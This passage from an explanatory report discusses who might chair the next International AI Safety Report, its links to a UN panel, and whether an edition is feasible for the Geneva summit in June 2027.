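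Bengio holds posts with both the Report and the UN panel, which connects them informally. Pouget and colleagues recommended shared members as one way to link the two bodies. Bengio knows what each group is working on and can stop them from duplicating a chapter. But if both reach the same conclusion, outsiders have less reason to treat the agreement as independent confirmation. He also has to divide his limited time between them.

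### Who will chair the next edition, and when?

Nobody appears to have named a Chair for the next edition. The extension of Bengio's appointment covered only the 2026 edition, and no public document seems to show a further extension. He could be reappointed, perhaps with a co-chair to share the work, or the government could choose someone new. With DSIT gone, it is unclear which minister would decide.

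The next summit will take place in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. No edition of the Report seems to have been announced for that summit.

The timing of the next edition will show whether the Report is published yearly or timed to the summits. A yearly edition would be due in February 2027, and one for the Geneva summit in about June. February already looks difficult. Mila's contract for the 2026 edition began eight months before publication. On the same schedule, a February edition would have needed a contract by June 2026, and no contract for a new edition appears to be public.

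June is still feasible. On the same timetable, the writers would have to start work in October 2026. DSIT published its first notice about the last contract more than nine months before the 2026 edition, so a similar notice for Geneva would have come out by early September. No such notice has appeared, which is a mild warning sign, though the government could use another kind of contract or work faster.

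A June edition would also compete with the UN panel's next annual report, which Mila expects to inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Governments could receive two assessments of AI within about a month, possibly from the same Chair, and ministers would probably read only one.

The delay makes Bengio the most likely Chair if there is an edition for Geneva. He could ask many of the 2026 writers to return, whereas a new Chair would have to build a team while the first chapters were due.
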